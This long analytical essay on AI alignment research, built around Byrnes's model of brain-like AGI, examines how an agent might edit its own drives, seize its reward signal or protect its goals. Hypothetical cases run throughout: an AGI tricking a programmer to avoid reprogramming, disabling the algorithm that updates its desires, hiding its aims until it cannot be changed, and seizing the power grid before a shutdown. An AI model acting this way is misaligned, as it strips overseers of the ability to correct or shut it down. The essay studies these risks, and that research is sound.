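In an example from Byrnes, a brain-like AGI is looking for ways to get more done, and its Thought Generator produces the thought "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem." In his model, the evaluator scores this plan like any other. The plan may get a high valence, and if it does, the agent begins to carry it out.

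The hardwired circuits can let the plan through because the scorecard they receive has no entry for "this plan removes a drive." There was no evolutionary pressure to add one. A human who imagined brain surgery would at least predict pain, and the circuits would respond to that. For an AGI, the idea of editing its own reward function might produce the same scorecard as any other hour of programming. Nothing would then trigger an override, and the evaluator's guess would stand.

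The evaluator's guess about a plan to change its own drives is not very reliable, because it has never experienced the results of such an edit. Byrnes explains in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026) that the evaluator scores a new idea by matching pieces of it to older thoughts. If "surgery" has a weight of −4 and "getting more done" has +6, the plan scores +2, whatever the edit would do.

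Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that the Learning Subsystem has outwitted the Steering Subsystem, because neither subsystem is an agent.

### Four routes to self-editing

*What does a system modify when it modifies itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes changing a low-level rule, changing a control rule, and changing the norm by which a system evaluates its own revisions. In Byrnes's model, the evaluator and the hardwired circuits together act as that norm, because they determine which edits the agent carries out. An edit to either therefore also affects how the agent will judge its next edit.

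An agent can change what it wants in at least four ways:

| Target | What the agent does | When its desires change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward circuits | Adds, removes or reweights an innate drive | Mostly later, as the new rewards retrain the evaluator |
| Evaluator | Changes the weight on a concept | At once |
| Credit assignment | Chooses what to think about when a reward arrives | A little with each reward |
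| Experience | Seeks or avoids situations that would bring a reward | When the situation occurs |

Humans can barely use the first two routes, since brain surgery is much harder than editing software. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* also describes variations on them that would be open to an AGI with access to its own code. The AGI could change the learning rate of the algorithm that updates its desires, build a successor with different update code, or give itself a button that pauses each update so that it could inspect the change and cancel it before any weights changed.

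Good computer security wouldn't block the third route. Byrnes thinks that even an AGI that couldn't hack into itself could probably manipulate its motivations by thinking the right thoughts at the right time. He compares this to crying on purpose, which he can't do just by deciding to but can sometimes do by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

The update rule from the cake example shows why this route is awkward. Suppose an agent wants to like a colleague, whose weight is −2, and thinks about the colleague while eating a lunch that brings a reward of +5. "Lunch" already has a weight of +5, so the combined thought predicts 3, and the error is +2. With η at 0.5, both weights rise by 1, to −1 for the colleague and 6 for lunch. They now add up to 5, so the error is zero and further lunches of this kind change nothing. To progress further, the agent has to eat some lunches without thinking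 about the colleague. This lowers the weight of "lunch", so the next lunch eaten while thinking about the colleague produces a positive error again. If the agent keeps alternating, the colleague's weight approaches zero, so the agent stops disliking the colleague but doesn't come to like them.

Byrnes suspects that evolution favored brains in which this kind of control is difficult. The Thought Generator searches for thoughts with high valence, and one way to find them would be to distort the Thought Assessors. An animal that could easily learn to enjoy anything it chose would soon lose interest in food.

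The fourth route needs no special skill. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration." It works because his evaluator can't learn much from a reward he never experiences. In a reply to a reader of *The technical alignment problem*, he gives an example in which the danger comes from new ideas instead of a new pleasure. If he thought that reading nihilist philosophy might make him stop caring about his children's welfare, he would feel some motivation not to read it.

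### Deleting envy

An innate drive for envy would reward an agent for coming out ahead of its rivals. Byrnes would rather not give an AGI such a drive. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he lists status-seeking among the human traits that an AGI probably shouldn't have, and he would also omit "Schadenfreude Reward," which makes it pleasant to think of an enemy suffering. But programmers might install envy anyway to make an AGI competitive.

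The agent considers deleting its envy drive. It predicts that it would stop trying to beat its rivals and that its friends would trust it more. Under its current values, giving up the victories scores −2 and the extra trust scores +3. The edit scores +1 in total, while making no change scores 0, so the agent deletes envy.

Envy affected that decision only through the desire to win, which it had trained and which counted for 2 points. The evaluator doesn't add a penalty for losing a drive as such. If winning had been worth 4 points, the edit would have scored −1 and the agent would have kept its envy, but only because it wanted to keep winning.

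Even the 2 points depend on exactly what the agent has learned to want. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out that some preferences don't count against their own removal. Someone whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage won't object to wearing a mask that filters out the smell, because all they dislike is smelling it. Envy could be similar. If the agent has learned only to dislike the sight of a rival ahead of it, deleting envy scores the full +3, because the sight will no longer bother it. The edit loses 2 points only if the agent wants to be ahead in the future, whether or not it will still care by then.

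Deleting the drive doesn't immediately delete the desire. The evaluator stores its weights separately from the reward function, so right after the edit the agent wants to win as much as ever. Its desire fades when it wins and gets no reward. The first such victory produces an error of −2, which lowers the weight on winning from 2 to 1. The agent could also have set this weight to zero directly, with or without deleting the drive:

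| Edit | Weight right after the edit | After 1 win | After 2 wins | After 4 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drive | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Set the weight to zero | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.88 |
| Do both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the weight to zero has only a temporary effect if the drive is still there, because every victory brings a reward of 2 and rebuilds the desire. After one win, the agent is equally competitive under either of the first two edits, but its desire is fading under one and growing under the other.

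Byrnes expects most desires to fade once their reward stops. In *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*, he argues that people keep learning from reward throughout their lives and mostly don't get stuck with what they learned as children. As evidence, he says that the effects of parenting style on behavior wear off after children grow up, and that American attitudes to gay marriage changed enormously among people who were already adults. This evidence is indirect, since people can also change their minds in response to new arguments. Byrnes accepts some exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

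The agent's desire to win could outlast its envy in the way a phobia can persist. A learned reaction, such as David Burns's fear of heights, can continue if nothing contradicts it. If the agent deleted envy and then avoided all competition, it would never experience a win that brought no reward, so its weight on winning could stay at 2 for years.

The agent's score for the edit depends on whether it foresees any of this. If it expected to keep wanting to win, it would also expect to keep competing, and its friends would have no new reason to trust it, so the edit would seem pointless and score about zero. The edit scores +1 only if the agent predicts that its desire to win will fade, or plans to remove that desire too. The agent's world model can predict the fading as it predicts anything else, but the evaluator judges the result by the agent's current desires.

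Side effects are harder to foresee. Suppose the agent values its chess skill at 4 points and hasn't noticed that it practices mainly to beat its rivals. After the edit removes envy, practice is merely tedious, so the agent stops and its skill declines. If it had foreseen this, the edit would have scored −3. Once it noticed the decline, it might want envy back. It would no longer care about winning, but recovering its skill would add 4 points and losing its friends' trust would subtract 3, so reinstalling the drive would score +1.

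### Wanting to want something

Byrnes says that people can think about their own preferences just as they can think about football, calculus or sleeping, and that the Thought Assessors score those thoughts too. Higher-order preferences therefore don't require a second evaluator.

His main example is an AGI whose programmers want it to obey the law. He asks whether it values obeying the law, and whether it values the fact that it has that value.

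Let a be the value the agent places on obeying the law, and let p be any further value, positive or negative, that it places on being an agent that wants to obey it. An agent that wants to obey the law is likely to do so, so having that preference is worth a + p. The first answer depends on the sign of a, and the second depends on the sign of a + p.

| Values obeying the law? | Values valuing it? | Example | What the agent is motivated to do |
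|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a = 4, p = 0, total 4 | Obey the law and keep wanting to |
| Yes | No | a = 4, p = −6, total −2 | Obey the law for now, but get rid of the wish to obey |
| No | Yes | a = −1, p = 3, total 2 | Break the law when it suits, but try to become law-abiding |
| No | No | a = −1, p = 0, total −1 | Break the law when it suits and stay that way |

The AGI has a reason to edit itself if it values obeying the law but doesn't value having that preference, or the reverse. Byrnes notes that its programmers would want to prevent the edit in the first case and allow it in the second. If the AGI values neither obeying the law nor having that preference, it has no motive to reform, so any improvement has to come from the programmers.

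Byrnes expects the two answers to agree by default, just as an AGI that likes the thought of a better solar cell should also like the thought of wanting one. If the AGI has no separate opinion about its wish to obey the law, p is zero and both answers depend on a alone. The same reasoning applies at the next level up. p can be large enough to reverse the answer only if the AGI has some separate source of pride or shame.

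Byrnes's feelings about his own future, which he describes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, mostly fit this argument. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He could still enjoy dessert with different tastes, but his children would be worse off without his love, and their welfare matters to him now.

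Humans have many preferences they would rather not have, so the default can fail. Byrnes thinks the exceptions almost always involve pride or shame about how other people see us, which he traces to Approval Reward. In the notation above, shame makes p negative. If someone is ashamed of being envious, and no longer being an envious person is worth another 4 points to them, deleting envy scores +5 instead of the +1 in the earlier example.

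The person with the mask is an exception that doesn't involve pride. They dislike the smell but have no wish to keep disliking it. Byrnes's argument works for preferences about what will happen, such as whether the agent obeys the law, because losing the preference makes the preferred outcome less likely. It doesn't apply to a reaction such as disliking a smell, which matters only while it lasts.

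### Seizing the reward signal

Wireheading is the most extreme edit an agent could make to its own drives. The name comes from experiments in which a rat could press a lever to send current through a wire in its brain. Some rats pressed it for 24 hours without eating, drinking or resting, until they collapsed. An AGI might get the same effect by hacking into its Steering Subsystem and setting valence to the highest possible number.

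This possibility creates a dilemma for engineers. They normally want an evaluator to accurately predict the reward a plan will bring, a property Byrnes calls "inner alignment." Suppose honest work on a solar cell would bring a reward of 10 and seizing the reward signal would bring 1,000. An accurate evaluator scores the seizure at 1,000, so the agent goes ahead with it. If the evaluator gives the seizure a low score, the agent keeps working on solar cells, but the evaluator is inaccurate, so by definition the agent is not inner-aligned.

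An AGI's past rewards can't rule out an evaluator that values reward itself. If the AGI has been rewarded only for progress on solar cells, its whole history fits an evaluator that values that progress. But it fits one that values getting rewards equally well, as any history would. The two evaluators would give different judgments only about situations the AGI hasn't met yet, such as having access to its own reward signal.

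In practice, Byrnes expects something in between. Most people want to feel good but also care about other things, which he calls a weak wireheading drive. Someone with a strong one would care only about reward. As he argued with the example of candy and neural signals, the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit. Timing also helps keep the drive weak, because credit may go mainly to whatever comes slightly before the reward, and the reward signal comes too late.

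An agent with a weak wireheading drive might well refuse to wirehead. For example, it might score the plan at −5 because it expects that seizing the reward signal would end its work on solar cells. But one direct experience could change this, as a first dose of cocaine might for someone who had only read about it. Suppose a software bug gives the agent a reward of 1,000 while it is thinking about tampering with its reward. The prediction error is 1,005, so with η at 0.5 the score for tampering jumps to about 498. An agent that understood this would have the same reason to avoid its reward register that Byrnes has to avoid cigarettes.

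The agent wouldn't gain anything by fooling itself either, as long as its present desires are about the world. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes imagines a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who thinks the moon is wonderful wouldn't make themselves believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to their ceiling, because their current value function would score that plan poorly for including the loss of the real moon. Still, people do believe comforting falsehoods, perhaps because a comforting thought can score well before they consider what it leaves out.

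In the envy example, the agent deleted envy because it wanted its friends' trust more than it wanted to win. If its evaluator predicted reward perfectly, the agent would instead keep envy and rewrite it to give a reward of 1,000 every second, with or without a rival, because that edit would score much higher. Rewriting any other innate drive this way would work equally well, so the agent's decisions about its drives would no longer depend on what it had learned to value from them.

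### Ways out of the dilemma

Credit assignment keeps changing the evaluator, and Byrnes proposes to judge each change by whether it brings the evaluator closer to what the designers want, rather than by whether it makes the evaluator more accurate. A change that makes "I will secretly hack into my own Steering Subsystem" more attractive would improve the evaluator's predictions, but he still calls it "bad bad bad". The task is to prevent that change while allowing useful ones.

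Byrnes doesn't have a worked-out way to do this. One of his earlier ideas was to find the concept of the reward signal inside the AGI's world model and lock its value at neutral. A reader suggested never giving the world model any information about the reward, but admitted that this would stop working if the AGI began to inspect its own running code. Byrnes thinks turning off all changes after a certain time is too crude, because the wrong desires may come first. An AGI would probably learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learned to avoid misleading them, since people become visibly annoyed when they catch it.

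Byrnes's 2025 essay on sculpting desires describes a choice between two dangers. If credit assignment runs for too long, the AGI's desires will closely fit the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, an AGI whose reward depends on human feedback might kidnap people's families to get good reviews. If credit assignment stops too early, the AGI's desires depend on the order in which it learned things and on how it extends vague ideas like "human flourishing" to situations nobody has imagined. Byrnes thinks selective updating could help. He suspects that human compassion already works this way, with the brain learning to recognize other people's feelings only when those people are present. Otherwise, we might gradually learn to ignore the suffering of people who aren't there.

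One commenter on *The technical alignment problem* prefers the first side of the dilemma, an evaluator that matches the reward function, and would accept the risk of wireheading, which they consider low. They think engineers can fairly easily build a good reward function from large datasets that reflect human values. If the AGI absorbs those values before it becomes superhuman, the commenter expects it to protect them from then on.

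The last step of this argument seems to conflict with the first. An AGI that protects the values it learned early would refuse to seize its reward signal, even though doing so would bring more reward. Its evaluator would then differ from the reward function in the one case where matching it is dangerous. If the evaluator did match perfectly, a good reward function wouldn't be enough to prevent tampering. Engineers could add a penalty of 2,000 for tampering, but if tampering then gave a reward of 1,000 at every step, the agent would have gained more than it lost by the third step.

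Even a low risk of wireheading would be serious. Byrnes points out that the danger comes while the AGI is still planning, before it reaches the state people tend to picture, in which it is like a person on drugs, too blissful to do any harm. It would realize that humans were likely to shut it down and repair the fault, so a better plan would include first taking control of its surroundings, or perhaps the power grid.

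Shard theorists accept the other side of the dilemma, a mismatch between evaluator and reward. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* describes human values as "inner alignment failures" on the brain's reward circuitry. People come to care about their children, their friends and justice, and most wouldn't give these up to have a wire stimulate that circuitry. On this view, the only human-compatible values we know of came from such a mismatch, so engineers shouldn't try to eliminate it.

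This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that inner misalignment must be a disaster, but it doesn't tell engineers how to get a mismatch they would like. Byrnes makes a similar point about choosing a reward function and training environment and hoping that the right goal emerges. Many adults try to take care of their children, which shows that such a process can succeed, but many others don't.

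## Would a single evaluator protect its drives better than competing drives would?

An agent that can delete its envy can also delete its other drives, including any that its makers were counting on. The usual reason to expect it not to is that an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates it with an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded the agent to adopt the goal of burning books, it would then work against what it cares about now, so an agent that foresees this will refuse. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to adding a goal. A chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

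In Byrnes's model, this resistance comes from the ordinary scoring of thoughts. *The technical alignment problem* gives the example of an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop. The thought "I will let her reprogram me, and then I won't cure cancer" gets a low valence and is discarded, while "I will trick her into leaving me alone" gets a high valence, so the AGI keeps it and makes further plans from it.

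In that example, the AGI protects its desire to cure cancer. The innate drive that trained the desire has no direct role, and the AGI would be willing to lose the drive if it expected to go on curing cancer without it. So even if Omohundro is right, his argument shows only that an agent would protect a drive as far as its present desires depend on that drive.

### When does the argument hold?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form. Their agents can rewrite their own utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, at every step. Whether they do so depends on how they evaluate the future:

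- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent judges by its present function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
- A realistic agent judges by its present function and predicts correctly how the rewrite will change its behavior.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its interface. The bug lets it set its utility to 1 no matter what happens on the board. Suppose a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, and the agent plays one game per step. It wins 60 percent of its games now and would win 10 percent if it stopped caring. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady 0.6 per game adds up to 0.6 / (1 − 0.9), or 6. Counting from the next game on, the three agents value their options like this:

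| Agent | Leave the goal alone | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself. The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it might do so by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it will change itself only in ways that leave it acting optimally by its original utility function. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster.

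The proof assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, and that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions but never to the rewrite itself. It covers only changes to the agent's own goals. A realistic chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

The evaluator Byrnes describes meets half of the requirement for being realistic, because it scores every plan with its present weights. The other half depends on the Thought Generator, which has to predict how the agent will behave after the edit and can get this wrong. The agent that deleted envy judged the edit by its desires at the time, but failed to foresee that it would lose interest in practicing chess. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless once an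 agent's rationality is limited, as it would be in any AGI that someone could build.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument even for perfectly rational agents. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to its goals. Before the change, it may have been doing everything the goal required. Afterward the goal is no longer its own, so it doesn't act irrationally at any moment. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but they deny that rationality requires keeping it.

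This matters less for brain-like AGI than it might seem to, because the machine follows its valence signal whether or not philosophers would call the result rational. If the thought of abandoning a goal scores badly, the agent drops the thought. But the objection does describe one real possibility, which is that credit assignment can change an agent's desires gradually without the agent ever considering a plan to change them. No low score would then stop the process, and the agent would not object afterward.

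### When giving up a goal serves it

People may treat an agent differently because of what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) bases its counterexamples to that thesis on this. It describes an AGI that cares only about paperclips and whose nervous programmers are thinking of turning it off. A promise to look after the programmers wouldn't be credible, since the AGI would break it as soon as it was safe to do so. So the AGI rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes, because it couldn't make any paperclips if they turned it off.

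The AGI may need to change its goal, and not just its behavior, to produce more paperclips, because the programmers are reacting to both. Their reaction violates the assumption in Everitt and colleagues' proof that the world never responds to a rewrite, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Miller and colleagues expect an AGI to change its goals in this way only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see what its goals are. The agent that deletes envy to win its friends' trust meets all three conditions. But if it could convince its friends that it had deleted envy while secretly keeping it, it would gain their trust without giving up its victories, so its friends should want proof. This makes it easier for an agent to trade away a drive that others can inspect.

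In Omohundro's harsher examples, a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to save the others. A system might also add a goal to deter enemies who see it, such as a wish for revenge even when revenge would harm the system. In each case the system judges the change by its present goals but ends up with different ones.

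### An agent that wants to stop learning

Everitt and colleagues' agents start with a fixed utility function. In brain-like AGI, the evaluator starts out random and credit assignment keeps changing it, which is how the AGI acquires any sensible desires at all. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning keeps altering a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will try to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

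An AGI built like a brain could stop its desires from changing with little loss of ability. A separate algorithm updates them, so the AGI could disable that algorithm and keep getting smarter. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes expects that DEDRA, his desire-driven agent, will as soon as she can sabotage the demon that edits her desires, unless she has come to like what it does.

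An agent that protected its learned values would also keep its mistakes. The agent that learned +5 for "cake" and, from disapproving friends, −8 for "watched" now has tolerant friends, and a few more dinners would teach it to enjoy eating with them. But its present weights give each of those dinners a score of −3. If staying at home scores 0, the agent has a reason to block the updates that would correct it. It would then be protecting its goals from its own innate drives, which would have rewarded those dinners with +5 but could no longer change what it had learned.

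An agent with a weak wireheading drive might be more open to correction, because an accurate evaluator would help it find the extra reward it wants. Relying on this desire is awkward, since it could also lead the agent to seize the reward signal.

Programmers who want to keep training such an AGI therefore face what Byrnes calls a "terrifying handoff between two different safety stories." Early in training, safety depends on the AGI not knowing how to prevent changes to its desires, even if it wants to. Once it knows how, safety depends on it being corrigible, meaning that it wants people to remain able to correct it and turn it off. A corrigible AGI would understand the training process, approve of it and leave it running. Byrnes leaves out making interference impossible for a highly intelligent AGI because he doesn't think it's realistic.

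If the ability to interfere arrives before the approval, the period between them is dangerous, and programmers might not notice it. Today, they train a system, see what it does, and turn it off and adjust it if they don't like the result. An AGI that is good at planning will treat being turned off and adjusted as one more obstacle to plan around, which Byrnes compares to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. Such an AGI might hide what it wants until its programmers can no longer change it.

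The AGI's approval of its training also has to be strong enough. Suppose the AGI expects further training to make it care less about solar cells, and it rates that change at −30 points by its present desires. It will leave the training alone only if it values "my training continues undisturbed" at more than 30. As it becomes more capable, it can achieve more of what it now wants, so it might rate losing those desires at −300, and the same approval would be too weak. The approval is also a learned desire, so further training could erode it.

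Byrnes suggests two ways of creating it. If the reward function were exactly right, the demon's edits might make DEDRA value the demon's work. Engineers with tools for reading her world model could instead find the concept of the demon continuing its work and manually assign that concept a very high value. He suspects that even the first way would require such tools, because the rewards would have to be so precise.

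An AGI and its makers could disagree about whether to keep a drive such as curiosity. Byrnes worries that programmers will wait too long before switching curiosity off. By then, an AGI that had learned to love patterns in the digits of π might consider the change a serious loss. Everitt and colleagues describe the opposite problem. A realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore, even though its designers wanted to keep it, because exploring usually lowers the agent's expected utility in the short run.

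### Deleting envy under other rules

The agent deleted envy because its single evaluator found that the gain of 3 exceeded the loss of 2. Competing modules could reach a different decision with the same numbers. Suppose an envy module would lose 2 from the edit, an approval module would gain 3, and a recent defeat by a rival doubles the weight on envy.

| Rule | When calm | Just after a defeat |
|---|---|---|
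| One evaluator, fixed weights | +1, delete | +1, delete |
| One evaluator, weights that depend on the agent's state | +1, delete | −1, keep |
| Strongest bid wins | 3 beats 2, delete | 4 beats 3, keep |
| Every module has a veto | Envy objects, keep | Envy objects, keep |

If the strongest bid wins, the decision depends on which drive is aroused when the question comes up. A single evaluator has the same weakness if the hardwired circuits adjust its weights to the agent's state, as they do for food and hunger. With only two drives and a yes-or-no choice, adding the scores and comparing the bids always give the same answer.

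A single evaluator and competing drives can reach different decisions when a third drive is involved. Suppose the agent's rivals also lead it to interesting problems, so deleting envy would have a value of −1.5 for a curiosity module. A single evaluator now gets 3 − 2 − 1.5, or −0.5, and keeps envy. Under the strongest-bid rule, approval still bids 3, envy bids 2 and curiosity bids 1.5, so the agent deletes envy. A drive that several others mildly depend on is therefore safer with a single evaluator, which adds up small losses that the strongest-bid rule compares one at a time.

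Flipping is more serious for an edit than for a choice between pasta and a walk, because a deletion may be permanent. Suppose the agent considers deleting its envy once a day, and does so only if it is calm, which happens on a random one day in ten. The chance that envy lasts 30 days is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent. The agent almost certainly ends up without envy, even though it would choose to keep it on nine days out of ten.

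A single evaluator could naturally avoid this by using the weights envy will have over the whole period the edit affects, instead of today's weight. If envy counts double on nine days out of ten, its average weight is 1.9, and the edit scores 3 − 3.8, or −0.8, even on a calm day. The agent must already have learned to do this, though, just as it must learn not to shop for dinner on a full stomach. Engineers could also require an edit to pass on several days, which would work equally well for modules.

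### What a veto protects

A veto keeps envy in both columns of the table, but only because the envy module objects to losing future victories. A module trained by ordinary reinforcement learning might not object, because its value function predicts the reward that its own drive will bring. Suppose the agent's rivals are usually ahead, so the envy module expects a total of −5 from now on. Deleting the drive would end the punishments and raise the total to 0. A module that foresaw this would support its own deletion, and a pain module would do so even more readily. These modules resemble Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent. A module will defend its drive only if it judges the future by its current aims and can foresee what the edit would do.

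Where modules do block edits, a veto protects even the weakest drive, but it also makes useful changes hard to make. If each of ten drives independently has a 20 percent chance of blocking a proposed edit, the edit passes about 11 percent of the time. With twenty drives, it passes about 1 percent of the time. The agent would keep an oversensitive fear drive if the fear module blocked any reduction. If programmers had installed envy by mistake, the veto would protect envy too.

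The modules could escape the deadlock by making deals, as committee members can. If a coin flip will decide which of two drives an edit removes, both modules may expect to gain on average and agree to the edit beforehand. If the agreement is binding, one of them then loses its drive, so vetoes protect every drive only as long as the modules can't or won't make such deals.

An agent might also find a way around the rule. Omohundro considers a system built to feel revulsion at the thought of changing its own code, and he expects it to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve. It could build a separate agent to do the work, or add a new layer of software on top of its old code and change only that layer. Similarly, an agent whose envy module could veto edits might build a successor without envy. To prevent this, the envy module would have to recognize and veto every plan that leads to the same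 result.

### How an evaluator trades drives away

With a single evaluator, no drive has a guaranteed place. The agent will give up any drive if it gains more than it loses by its own overall ranking of plans, and it loses least by giving up the drives behind its weaker desires. Each trade is an improvement by the ranking the agent has at the time, but a series of trades can still leave it worse off by the ranking it started with, because giving up a drive changes the evaluator that will judge the next trade.

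Suppose an AGI wants above all to invent better solar cells, and its makers have also given it drives for approval and sympathy. Both drives take up time, and deleting either would add 5 points' worth of progress on solar cells. The AGI values people's approval at 4 and their happiness at 4. It also takes pride in being kind. This pride is worth another 3 and depends on the approval drive. The AGI stays kind as long as it has the sympathy drive.

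| Edit | Gain | Loss by the original desires | Score at the start | Score after the first edit has taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete approval | 5 | 4 | +1 | Already done |
| Delete sympathy | 5 | 4 + 3 | −2 | +1 |

At the start, the AGI would refuse to delete sympathy. But it deletes approval first, and its pride in being kind then fades because nothing rewards it. Deleting sympathy now scores +1, so the AGI does that too. Each step looked like an improvement when the AGI took it, but by its original desires, losing both its social drives is worth 1 − 2, or −1.

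A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would avoid this by foreseeing the second edit, judging both edits by its original desires and refusing the first. So a single evaluator protects the agent's overall ranking of plans only if the agent looks far enough ahead, and even then it doesn't protect any particular drive. If deleting sympathy had been worth 8 to the solar cell project, the AGI would have foreseen the consequences and deleted it anyway.

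Miller and colleagues tell a similar story about two AGIs, one devoted to paperclips and the other to thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. A stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Surrender serves their new goal better, because peace would produce so many more thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximizer ends up hating paperclips, although it agreed to every change.

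Miller and colleagues suggest that the AGI could prevent this by agreeing to the first change only on the condition that any later change also make it better off by all its past goals. This condition would have preserved the solar cell AGI's sympathy, since that edit scored −2 by its original desires. But it also makes the agent a worse partner, because the thumbtack maximizer has less reason to trust an ally whose old desire for paperclips still limits how it can change.

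### Stability without unity

Competing drives could also be a problem because they might not last. Omohundro thinks a system made of many parts often behaves irrationally as a whole because two or more parts, each locally rational, conflict with one another. An AGI that examined its own design would have an incentive to remove such conflicts, since they waste resources. A mind made of competing modules might therefore give itself a single evaluator, much as the paperclip and thumbtack maximizers merged their goals.

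Byrnes argued in 2021 that an agent doesn't have to be unified to be stable when it reflects on itself. His example was a system made up of himself and AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing program. AlphaZero is trained to win at chess, not to promote world peace. Byrnes would still enjoy having it around and wouldn't feel any urge to give it his own goals.

Byrnes also wouldn't retrain his low-level senses to maximize the reward that guides his decisions, even if he could edit his brain freely. A camper who wakes up and sees a huge spider running toward him gets a negative reward. If that reward retrained his vision as well as his plans, he might learn not to see spiders. Byrnes wants accurate senses, so he has a good reason to let them learn from a different signal. The songbird likewise uses one signal to train its vocal muscles and another to decide when to practice.

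The comparison's main limit, which Byrnes points out, is that AlphaZero is harmless because it only plays chess. If it could pursue its goal by any means, he would very much want its goal to match his own. He also admits to some conflict with his own brainstem, which makes him turn back at a narrow footbridge he knows is safe. Parts of a mind with different goals might start to trick or hack each other, and he thinks we would be "nuts to ignore" that possibility.

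A reader also argued that evolution could adjust the balance between a bird's motives over millions of birds in a fairly stable environment, but that the same methods may fail in an AGI that can modify itself and whose parts are changing in relative strength. Byrnes accepted that this was possible, and replied that engineers will have no choice but to handle conflicting goals inside an AGI.

The pairing of Byrnes and AlphaZero resembles his senses and plans more than it resembles envy and approval. His eyes and his plans do different jobs, so removing one wouldn't help the other. But when two modules compete to control the same actions, removing one would give the other more control. Byrnes's argument therefore shows that an agent with several learners can be stable, but it gives little reason to expect stability when drives clash over what to do next.

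### Should anyone lock the values in?

If a single evaluator can trade away the drives its makers care most about, the makers might want to fix certain values permanently. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls the difficulty the "value drift dilemma." If programmers don't lock in some values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what an AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral growth and make the AGI brittle, so it may fail when the world no longer fits the concepts it started with.

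Byrnes pairs this with a second dilemma, a more concise version of the choice in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* between updating an AGI's desires for too long and stopping too early. Even after the updates stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. An AGI that can disable its own training could make this choice instead of its designers, and the goal-preservation argument suggests that it would stop the updates.

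Byrnes finds all of these options intuitively unacceptable. He says he kept rejecting one plan because of one side of a dilemma and the next plan because of the other. He now thinks this was a mistake, because human societies would face the same dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. For example, people fear brainwashing, yet they are often glad that their desires have changed with age. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to let learning and values continue to develop, trusting the AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

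He has also given up the intuition that stopping the updates early would make an AGI kinder and less ruthless. He had connected this intuition with his 2025 essay, though he doesn't think that what he wrote there was wrong. He now thinks that stopping early produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on rewarding the right thing in the first place, so an AGI that froze its own desires would not be kinder as a result.

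His trust in the AGI's foresight raises the same issue as the solar cell example. The AGI will preserve its sympathy if it foresees where a series of edits will lead and still cares when it decides whether to make the first one. Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote that an AGI could undo its designers' choices by modifying itself or building successors. He expects all his proposals to be "reflectively stable, if they work at all," meaning that the AGI would choose to keep the motives they gave it, but he adds that he didn't think about this very carefully.

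His expectation has some merit, since an AGI with Approval Reward could be proud of being kind, and this pride would count against any plan to become less kind. Byrnes also looks for sources of pride that don't depend on a false belief, which a smart AGI would soon correct. He suspects that people take pride in sharing what they love partly because thoughts about themselves and thoughts about others affect each other in the brain. That effect might last even in an AGI that fully understood it. The pessimist in his dialogue calls the arrangement a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan" and doubts that it would survive an unprecedented capacity for self-modification.

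The approval drive may be the weakest point, because it supports the pride that protects sympathy but needs protection itself. People are often proud of being kind or honest, but many are embarrassed by how much they want to be liked. If an AGI felt the same way, it would have another reason to delete the approval drive, and its pride in being kind might then fade.
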